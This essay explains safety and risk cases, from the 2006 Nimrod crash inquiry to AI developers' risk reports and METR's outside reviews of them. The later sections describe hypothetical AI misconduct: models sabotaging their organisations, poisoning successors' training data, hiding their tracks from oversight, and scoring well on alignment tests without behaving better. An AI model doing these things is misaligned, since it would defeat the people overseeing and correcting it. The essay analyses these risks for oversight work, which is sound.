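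The models in these studies are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but a reviewer would still need to know how a suggestion arose. Gohar and colleagues therefore want each card to name any software that helped find the defeater, so that readers can allow for what the software tends to miss.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod finished refuelling in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew received fire and smoke warnings. They sent a distress call and turned towards Kandahar airfield, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage they couldn't reach, which had no automatic fire suppression. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode. All 14 people on board died.

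*The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned inquiry led by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that fuel had touched a pipe carrying very hot air, most likely after overflowing during the refuelling. Engineers had increased the risk of fire three times, by installing the pipe in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and adding permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

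The safety case should have revealed this. Work on it ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

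The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written by the regulator for British military aircraft, lists several of the errors.

| According to the safety case | In reality |
|---|---|
| The area had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | Some insulation was missing or in poor condition |
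| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

A simple calculation would have exposed the last error. If the rate applied to each aircraft, a leak every fortnight would require about 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. RAF mechanics and aircrew could have corrected some of the other errors from memory. But few people at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed, and the full version was available from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

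Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which shows that reviewers had several chances to catch the fire hazard. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the hot pipe, known as hazard H73, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company's representatives gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. The ministry's team approved the work without reading the reports carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. In November 2004 part of the hot-air system burst on another Nimrod, but even after this warning nobody dealt with the danger.

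Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this treated the safety case as paperwork, and the finished document then seemed to confirm what they already thought.

The 30 years of flying were evidence of safety, but there was an undercutting defeater because the aircraft's record under easier conditions was a poor guide to its safety in 2006. By then the aircraft was older, engineers had modified it, and the RAF was using it more heavily in places such as Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

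The review also covered budget cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which had distracted people from safety. Haddon-Cave still concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

### What Haddon-Cave recommended

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly. The Nimrod Review had recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed forces or their regulator write them instead of hiring contractors, that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft have a major role, and that the documents be short and easy to understand. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned that people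 find false comfort in complexity.

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had already heard some of these criticisms at his inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Witnesses said that consultants were writing safety cases with little help from staff, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod case started.

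Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, reported that the government had accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations. Outside the armed forces, the Office for Nuclear Regulation includes the Nimrod shortcomings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objects to the basic idea of arguing that a system is safe. In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson points out that someone can always construct such an argument and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. People who set out to prove safety will focus on favourable evidence and interpret unclear evidence in their favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson's solution is to stop approving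 systems on the basis of such arguments.

The Nimrod case fits this description well. Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems, the ministry's team and QinetiQ responsible for doing the safety case work badly, and he also blamed flaws in the aircraft's design. Leveson therefore goes too far in claiming that the accident investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases.

Leveson recommends that engineers start with the ways a system could cause harm. In a method called STPA, they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify control actions that would be dangerous, and work out how each could happen. When engineers applied it to a US missile defence system, they found so many ways to launch a missile by accident that testing and deployment stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended.

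That is impressive evidence for STPA as a way of finding hazards, but weaker evidence against assurance cases, because an author can use STPA to find the hazards and then write a case about how the engineers dealt with them. Leveson also describes a comparison on a Japanese cargo spacecraft, but it was between STPA and fault tree analysis, an older technique for tracing the causes of failures.

How far the objection applies also depends on the definition of "safety case". In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe. The objection applies less to a "risk case" in Haddon-Cave's sense, whose authors must also report which risks they haven't controlled.

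### Replies to Leveson

One reply is that confirmation bias is not unique to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. He was assuming that they don't, which someone would have to show. In a later message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he described the bias as a process in which people believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world accordingly and end up believing it more strongly. He thought that much less of this applied to system safety than others had suggested.

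An engineer in the *NYTimes* discussion agreed that the bias was a serious problem, but thought it affected every kind of regulation. The engineer had worked on a rail project with 50 people over three years. As staff came and went, the safety case helped the team keep track of which hazards they had dealt with. This is only one person's experience, but the benefit doesn't depend on persuading a regulator.

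Another response is to have someone independent challenge the case. The Military Aviation Authority's manual repeats a point from Tim Kelly, who developed the six-step method, that writing a case and criticising one require different skills and that organisations often neglect the second. But the Nimrod had an independent adviser who signed off reports without reading them, so an organisation also has to check what its reviewers did. It is much harder to approve a case unread if the reviewer has to list doubts in writing and the author has to answer each one in writing.

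Recorded doubts also help later reviewers. A reviewer who returns to the filter's case a year later can see that the company dismissed the risk of disguised threats, find the reason and check whether it still applies.

Reviewers and records don't help much if nobody looks for new hazards. Kelly and John McDermid, another York engineer, advised people writing cases for older aircraft to concentrate on finding hazards and deciding which ones need action first. They also recommended claiming that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". An author can hardly defend the claim about risks without listing them, but could still deliberately omit an inconvenient one.

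These replies show how to reduce the bias, but they don't measure the reduction. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all work at York and favour safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, they dismiss some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a case at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

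Even an honest author can make mistakes in reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, 2006) combines general lists of fallacies with a survey of real safety arguments, and groups the fallacies for engineers with no training in logic. The table applies five of them to the message filter.

| Fallacy | Example |
|---|---|
| Circular argument | The filter is reliable because its own logs show no missed threats |
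| Arguing from ignorance | Nobody has complained, so no threats are getting through |
| Unrepresentative sample | The filter works for all players because it works for adults |
| Fallacious composition | The filter and the moderators are each reliable, so the service as a whole is safe |
| Ignoring counter-evidence | The author cites the test but leaves out the moderators' reports of missed threats |

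The Nimrod case contains at least two of these flaws. Its authors ignored records of fuel leaks, and the belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" rested partly on an argument from ignorance.

Other reviewers have found cases with hardly any reasoning to criticise. The Military Aviation Authority noticed that cases for military aircraft were too often just stores of evidence, with nothing to connect the evidence to the safety claim. Kelly described authors who claim to have dealt with every known hazard and simply refer the reader to the list of hazards. In the Nimrod's list, 40% of the entries were still open.

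No one knows how common these mistakes are. Leveson states that most safety cases in the published literature are incorrect, but the slides contain no count. Companies keep many cases confidential, so the published ones may not be typical.

### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator with a long case and a list of doubts still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to help by calculating a confidence score for the whole argument, whereas the 95% bound for the message filter covers only the test.

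*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examines twelve such techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables with probabilities attached. An engineer estimates how likely each basic premise is and how strongly each claim depends on the ones below it, and software calculates the probability of the top claim from these estimates.

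Six other techniques, most of which use a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, separate doubt from lack of knowledge. In one version, the engineer gives each claim three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If nobody has tested the filter, the values would be 0, 0 and 1. If there is equally strong evidence for and against it, they might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. An ordinary probability could be 50% in both cases, even though the company should respond differently to each. The last technique uses weighted averages.

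Researchers usually supported a technique with an example in which it gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway thought this proved little, because a bad technique can sometimes give a sensible answer. They repeated the examples for ten of the twelve techniques, then looked for similar cases in which the answer was implausible, and found them for nine techniques.

#### A worked counterexample

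One of the Bayesian techniques also uses weighted averages. In its example, confidence that a piece of software computes the right result is the average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a mathematical proof that the software meets the specification. Suppose engineers check the proof and find it perfect, but discover that the specification is wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1 with equal weights, the result is

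(1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The proof shows only that the software meets the specification, and the specification requires the wrong thing. The engineers should have almost no confidence in the result, but a score of 0.5 suggests that the software is halfway to acceptable.

Averages also reward padding. Suppose the argument for the message filter needs four premises to be true. The company is 95% confident in three of them but only 5% confident that the test threats resemble real ones. The average is

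(0.95 + 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05) ÷ 4 = 0.725

If the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Now suppose the author adds six more necessary premises, each with 95% confidence. The average rises to 0.86, although the chance that all ten are true falls to about 3%. The argument has become slightly weaker, but its score has improved.

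Multiplying avoids this error only if the premises are independent, and the engineer still has to supply the 5% and the 95%. Graydon and Holloway note that the techniques come without strict rules for choosing such inputs, and that it may be impossible to write any. Two careful engineers could therefore get very different scores from the same case.

A flawed technique might still give better answers on average than unaided judgement. Testing this would take controlled experiments or studies of past projects, which researchers had rarely attempted. Until such studies are done, Graydon and Holloway advise against using the scores to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. A regulator would learn more from the 5% premise itself than from any score that combines it with other premises.

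### Whether assurance cases reduce accidents

Habli and colleagues found almost no serious research on whether money spent on safety cases improves safety more than the same money spent on other work. The main study they found, by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), relied on published literature and interviews. Many of the engineers interviewed liked safety cases, but that doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. Reports of successful projects are hard to compare because the systems differ so much.

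Serious accidents are also rare, so chance can easily hide or imitate an improvement. Suppose an industry has an average of four major accidents every ten years, and has only two in the decade after it introduces safety cases. If the risk had not changed, the chance of two accidents or fewer would be

e⁻⁴ × (1 + 4 + 4²/2) ≈ 0.24

Luck alone would therefore produce the apparent halving about one time in four. If ten similar industries had 20 accidents in total when 40 were expected, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. But ten industries are never that similar, and they would probably change other things during the same decade.

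Researchers can instead count minor accidents, which are more common. But a fall in minor accidents may have several causes. In the offshore industry, for example, companies were installing new safety equipment while they introduced safety cases.

An experiment could separate these causes, but a company would have to pay for the same safety work twice on similar systems. Companies are also reluctant to share their safety cases. Habli and colleagues point out that most other safety methods have the same problem, so weak evidence is not a reason to prefer an alternative. They ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, and for which systems.

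Habli and colleagues suggest studying the steps by which a case might prevent an accident. For aircraft software, researchers could compare teams that write a structured safety case with teams that keep a detailed list of hazards or follow the industry's software standard. They would use interviews and observation to find out which teams understood the dangers better, then count safety incidents over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference for conventional braking software but might reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They expect such a study to be expensive, and think observing one team at work is a more realistic start.

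## Company risk reports and their outside reviewers

Anthropic publishes a system card whenever it releases a model. Since October 2025 it has also published risk reports, in which it makes its case for how much risk its models pose, given its safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has publicly reviewed several of these reports, so readers can compare the company's argument with an outsider's criticism.

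### How a risk report goes beyond a system card

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under version 3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic planned to publish one every three to six months and listed the ways in which the report goes further than its system cards:

- It covers the company's safeguards and security as well as the properties of its models.
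- It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use.
- It gives an overall judgement of each risk and considers the benefits of the company's work.

The second point fills a gap left by system cards, which Anthropic writes for releases. A model that never leaves the company might not get a card, even if staff use it to write code that later models depend on.

Anthropic rated four risks in February.

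| Risk | How it could happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power, or people lose control of them | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups use a model to obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
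| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups use a model to create weapons more destructive than any past pandemic | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic considers both the marginal and the absolute level of each risk. The marginal risk is what its own models add to the risk from other companies' models. The absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten companies sold equally dangerous models, withdrawing one would hardly reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully report a low marginal risk even though the absolute risk was high.

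Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its continued work on AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because staying in business lets it do other useful things. Someone who doubts the benefits could accept all four ratings and still reject this conclusion.

A risk report takes much of its evidence from the system cards but doesn't replace them. Anthropic limits the reports to a few catastrophic risks, so a buyer who wants to know about bias has to look elsewhere.

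### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 committed the company to writing an "affirmative case" for any model that passed a certain level of capability. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from misaligned goals, meaning goals the model's developers didn't intend, and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. No model had reached that level of capability, but Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice version about Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They knew of no complete case of this kind from any other leading AI developer.

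They called it a risk report because "safety case" might imply that Anthropic had achieved a level of risk fixed in advance, when they were only describing what they thought the level was. The filter's case has a fixed limit of 1 missed threat in 1,000, and its claim is false if the true rate is higher. A risk report gives an estimate instead, so the reader still has to decide whether that much risk is acceptable.

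Bowman and colleagues concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Their argument had two layers. The upper layer consisted of three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks.
- It can't reliably cover its tracks while doing complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

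They didn't think these claims were enough on their own, so they also examined nine specific pathways to a catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had presented enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, and "mostly" agreed with the second and third general claims.

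Several of METR's objections were to warrants. For example, Anthropic had cited the fact that users can easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model is unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought the two were almost unrelated, since a very capable model can also be easy to trick. METR also wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning the results that would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently.

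METR's review led Anthropic to improve the report. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had made changes in response. Anthropic also gave METR all the text it had redacted from the public version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). METR found them reasonable. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and a developer trying to deceive the reviewers could probably have succeeded.

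Anthropic prepared another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March. The company-wide report for February then covered sabotage together with the other three risks.

### Anthropic's case on automated research

The February section on automated research is only a few pages long, so it is a convenient example of how such an argument works. Anthropic's main worry is that AI could take over the work of AI research and make progress dangerously fast. The argument has four steps:

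1. AI research is the field that Anthropic understands best, so automation there can serve as an early sign for other fields.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research.
3. As long as a model can't fully automate research, the risk is low.
4. Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's most capable model, so the conclusion also holds for the others.

Most of the evidence is for the second step.

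| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests of doing AI research | Scored 0.613, above the limit of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it could soon replace an entry-level researcher |
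| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The two sets of internal tests were no longer useful for Anthropic's purpose. A nearly perfect score doesn't show whether a model is slightly or far better than the test requires. On the research tests, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher, but it scored above that. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey.

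Staff had to judge whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. They thought it had "raw power" but couldn't manage vague tasks lasting a week and didn't know enough about the company to set priorities. They estimated that the model increased their own productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. This wide range suggests that staff had very different experiences of the model or ways of estimating.

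### METR's review of the February section

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* has two versions, one covering the section as Anthropic published it and the other taking into account corrections that METR expected the company to make. In both, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this".

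A basic flaw in the survey was that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, they would all have chosen that answer, and the published result would have been the same. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

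In Anthropic's favour, matching an entry-level researcher is a low bar. A model that can't do that job is unlikely to run a whole research programme, so even a 40% chance of clearing the bar would not mean a 40% chance of catastrophe. But Anthropic needed to show that the model would probably not clear it by a wide margin, and the survey couldn't show that.

METR also doubted that staff could answer accurately, because its own randomised trials of software developers had found that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. Its smaller complaints were that sixteen people is a small sample and that the survey's wording might have influenced their answers. The title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

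#### The missing answer

In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Five of the 16 had at first given answers that implied otherwise. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

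One answer would not have changed the overall result, but the error made the main piece of evidence look less mixed than it was. Nearly a third of the staff had initially given answers that pointed to more risk. Anthropic had disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card, but the risk report's table of evidence showed only the final result.

METR also noticed that Anthropic had contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. Anyone whose answer implied lower risk because they had misunderstood the question had no chance to correct it. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, and it rated this issue as minor.

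#### Gaps between the claims

Two other steps in the argument had flaws that better survey results would not have fixed. First, Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for all fields without arguing that it would be the first field in which AI became dangerous. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted a comparison of how well AI performs in different fields.

Second, progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. Suppose AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic could then truthfully claim its research was not fully automated, but the dangers it described could still arise. This possibility is an undercutting defeater for the third step of Anthropic's argument.

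The table shows METR's ratings in the updated version of the review.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
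| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its reports will need to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

METR accepted the third claim because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and in the months since the release nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a field of research. The lack of reports is good evidence only if people would have noticed such automation and reported it, which seems likely for a field in which many organisations work but less likely for research inside a single company. The evidence from public use also came after the release, so it can't show that Anthropic had good enough reasons for its rating in February.

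### Why the verdict depends on a stated argument

METR could agree with the conclusion and reject the case for it because Anthropic had written both down. If the company had published only the table of test results, METR could have criticised the survey's wording and sample size but would have had no basis for calling the evidence inadequate. Sixteen opinions are too few to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, though they might be plenty for deciding which software tools to improve.

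The second row of METR's table is the clearest example. Anthropic claimed that a model poses little risk of this kind if it can't fully automate research. This claim is a warrant, and no test of Opus 4.6 could confirm or refute it. METR could start with Anthropic's own words, whereas Khuu and colleagues had to infer OpenAI's requirements before they could assess the GPT-5 system card.

Stating an argument also makes it easier to see what kind of fix each flaw needs. Anthropic can correct the count of survey answers by changing a sentence. A better survey would improve the evidence for the second step of its argument, but only a new argument about partial automation would fix the third step.

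### The eight claims of August 2026

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a much longer report, the 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the situation as of 15 July. Its section on misalignment focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release.

Anthropic first defined a misaligned computation as one that could influence what the model does and that a reasonable person with full understanding would consider unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's written principles. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it occurs across a wide range of situations, "context-dependent" if it occurs only in particular ones, and "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. It is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the catastrophes the report covers.

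The argument consists of eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that is severe but context-dependent is low.
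5. Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. The threats that Anthropic considered are sufficient.
8. The risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineered is low.

The claims fit together through a sum. Anthropic lists eight pathways to a catastrophe, nearly the same as those in the pilot, and divides the total risk as follows:

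total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Claim 7 is the reason for thinking the second term small, and claim 8 covers the third. The first term is the sum of the risks from known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. Each of these is a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

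For known misalignment, the chance is high because Anthropic has already seen examples. The argument that this risk is low therefore depends on the other two factors, which claims 2 and 5 cover. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mainly on the first factor, arguing in claim 3 that such misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 6, on safeguards, adds only modest support.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that these formulas are true by definition. Any misalignment is either known or unknown, and either pervasive or context-dependent. The formulas don't help anyone find the numbers, but they are useful because they show which claims a doubt concerns. A reader who thinks the safeguards are weak, for example, knows to look at claims 5 and 6.

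Claim 7 serves the same purpose as the assumption in Kelly's factory press example that the engineers found every credible hazard. Mowshowitz thinks the eight pathways are useful but doesn't accept that addressing them also takes care of every other risk. Anthropic chose the list and designed its safeguards with those pathways in mind, so good results on them are a poor guide to how it would handle a risk it didn't anticipate.

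### How much rests on the first claim

Claim 1 doesn't appear in the formulas, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if it is false. Anthropic often argues that a problem is unlikely because it has seen no sign of one. This works only if a problem would have produced visible signs. For example, the lack of warning signs in earlier models is much weaker evidence if a model could have hidden them.

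Invented numbers make the effect clear. Suppose that, if claim 1 is true, some kind of misalignment has a 2% chance of occurring, would do 100 units of harm, and would meet safeguards that prevent 90% of that harm. The risk is

0.02 × 100 × 0.1 = 0.2 units

If claim 1 is false, two of the factors get worse together. The past lack of warning signs is less reassuring, so suppose the chance rises to 20%. The safeguards also work less well, because they depend on people noticing a problem, so suppose they prevent only half of the harm:

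0.2 × 100 × 0.5 = 10 units

The risk is 50 times as high. Now suppose that a reader is 95% confident in claim 1. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69 units

This is more than three times the original figure, and over 70% of it comes from the 5% chance that claim 1 is false. Estimating each factor on the assumption that claim 1 is true, then multiplying them, would give a figure that is much too low. A reviewer with only a day should probably spend most of it on claim 1.

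The claim is hard to test because it concerns the ability to avoid being noticed. The first limitation Anthropic lists in the section is that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks claim 1 is probably true for now, but questions how strong the evidence for it is and expects the claim to become less true over time.

Mowshowitz also rejects claim 6. If severe and pervasive misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have missed it during training and testing, so in that case readers should be less confident that the company would notice it in time to limit the harm.

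Anthropic included Claude's review of the whole misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, one of Claude's concerns was that training might have improved the models' results on the alignment tests without improving their behaviour elsewhere. People can check criticism like this, so the company can use it whatever its source. Praise from Claude would be worth much less, because the assessment is about whether Claude can be trusted.

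### From "very low" to "low"

In August Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It reasoned that the claims supported "very low" for the eight pathways, but that greater uncertainty justified the more cautious rating. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

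Mowshowitz agrees with the new rating but notes that the argument would have led to it anyway. Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberate engineering as "low". The overall risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it couldn't have been "very low" even with no uncertainty about the rest. This would have been obvious if Anthropic had used numbers. With words, a reader can't tell how many "low" risks add up to a medium one, or how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one.

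A change in a headline rating also draws attention away from parts of a long report that may deserve it more. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that most coverage focused on the new rating, but that the most serious disclosure was in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but now thinks they are worthwhile, because Anthropic revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among the main threats. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic had changed two of its thresholds since February, those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone comparing the two reports therefore has to check whether the thresholds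 changed as well as the models.

### What METR could see and publish

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's response to the eight claims, published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced better access for independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

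Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence in it, but not whether the company described that evidence correctly. For example, METR discovered the miscounted answer in the February survey because Anthropic had shared further details in correspondence. METR couldn't have found the error from the risk report alone.

METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research in the same August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had judged in the August report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress, but said it was less confident about this.

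METR again accepted a company's view of the risk but disputed part of the argument for it. This time the disagreement could have practical consequences, because an early warning threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high. The review appeared almost four months after the date it describes.

On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a broader study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

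| METR's work | Material METR could use | Anthropic's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the February section on automated research | The report, a private supplement, answers to questions and evidence from an earlier review | Redaction and veto, neither of them used |
| Review of the August section on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto, neither of them used |
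| Review of the August section on automated research | A private version of the report and extensive other private data | Redaction of private information |
| Assessment of how much AI speeds up research | Extensive private data | Redaction of private information, used on most of the key evidence |

METR had said in the spring that it wanted to end Anthropic's right to veto its reviews. The November terms mention only redaction, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is an important safeguard for readers because if a company can secretly block critical reviews, the published ones will look more favourable than the full set.

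Greater access, however, makes the reviewer's conclusions harder for the public to check. Anyone could compare METR's objections to the February survey with Anthropic's own account of it. METR saw better evidence for the November assessment, but readers can't examine most of it, so they have to trust METR's judgement. They also have to trust that METR stays independent of a company whose cooperation it needs.

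Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers start. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found some that its earlier search had missed. These led it to a fourth security incident, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and an assessment of four companies

In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for training its models. They call for another staff member to write a dissent and give each senior reviewer a veto. OpenAI acknowledges that full safety cases are still an aspiration.

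A written dissent is a practical way to collect defeaters. Writing a useful one requires reading the case, which the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to do. How well this works depends on who writes the dissent. A colleague may know the system far better than an outsider, but might hesitate to criticize a project that their managers want to finish.

The veto gives OpenAI's senior reviewers a power that METR doesn't have. METR can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but it can't stop the company from using or releasing a model. When each reviewer has a veto, one unconvinced person can block a case even if the majority accepts it. However, the public learns more from a published review than from an internal veto. The two arrangements would work well together.

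OpenAI's focus on training also partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' complaint about cases that start too late. At the training stage, a developer can still change how it builds the model. But there will be less evidence, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Google DeepMind includes safety cases in its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for severe risks. Under the 2025 version, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", a governance body within the company must find the safety case adequate before general release. The company also applies this kind of review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. If a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan.

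Google DeepMind's framework is closer to the offshore oil rules than a risk report is, because permission depends on someone accepting the case. But the company's own governance bodies make that decision, whereas the offshore regulator was independent of the operators.
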